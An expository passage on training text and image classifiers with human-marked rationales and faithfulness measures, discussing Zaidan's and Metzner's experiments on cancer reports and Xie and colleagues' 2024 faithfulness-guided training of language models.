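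Removing the clothing from the images and penalising confidence resembles what Zaidan and colleagues did in 2007 when they deleted the marked passages from film reviews, although with images this was the least reliable method. Showing only the clothing resembles what Metzner and colleagues did when they added rationales to their training data as separate texts. Their test reports came from the same cancer registries as their training reports, so any shortcut in the training data probably worked in the test too. Such a test could miss the method's main benefit, or even make it look like a loss.

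Text also differs from these images because people rarely mark all the evidence in it. Metzner and colleagues removed every marked passage from the reports and trained models on what was left. The standard model's accuracy was 88.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent with full reports, and the model with phrase attention reached 90.0 percent either way. The marked passages make up only about 4 percent of a report on average, and the rest evidently contains enough other signs of where the cancer began. A model can therefore learn to attend to the marked words without needing them for its decision. To test whether it needs them, researchers would have to remove them from new reports and see whether its predictions change more than they did before training on rationales.

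Some researchers skip human marks and train models for faithfulness directly. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* describes work by Xie and colleagues (2024), who trained three language models, one of them a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to produce explanations. They based their attention penalties on measures of faithfulness such as sufficiency, which worked better than other kinds of guidance. The method targets how the explanation relates to the model's decision, which human marks do not determine. But it inherits the weaknesses of the measures, and a model could learn to do well on one of them without becoming more faithful in other respects. It also gives no particular reason to expect people to find the explanations convincing.
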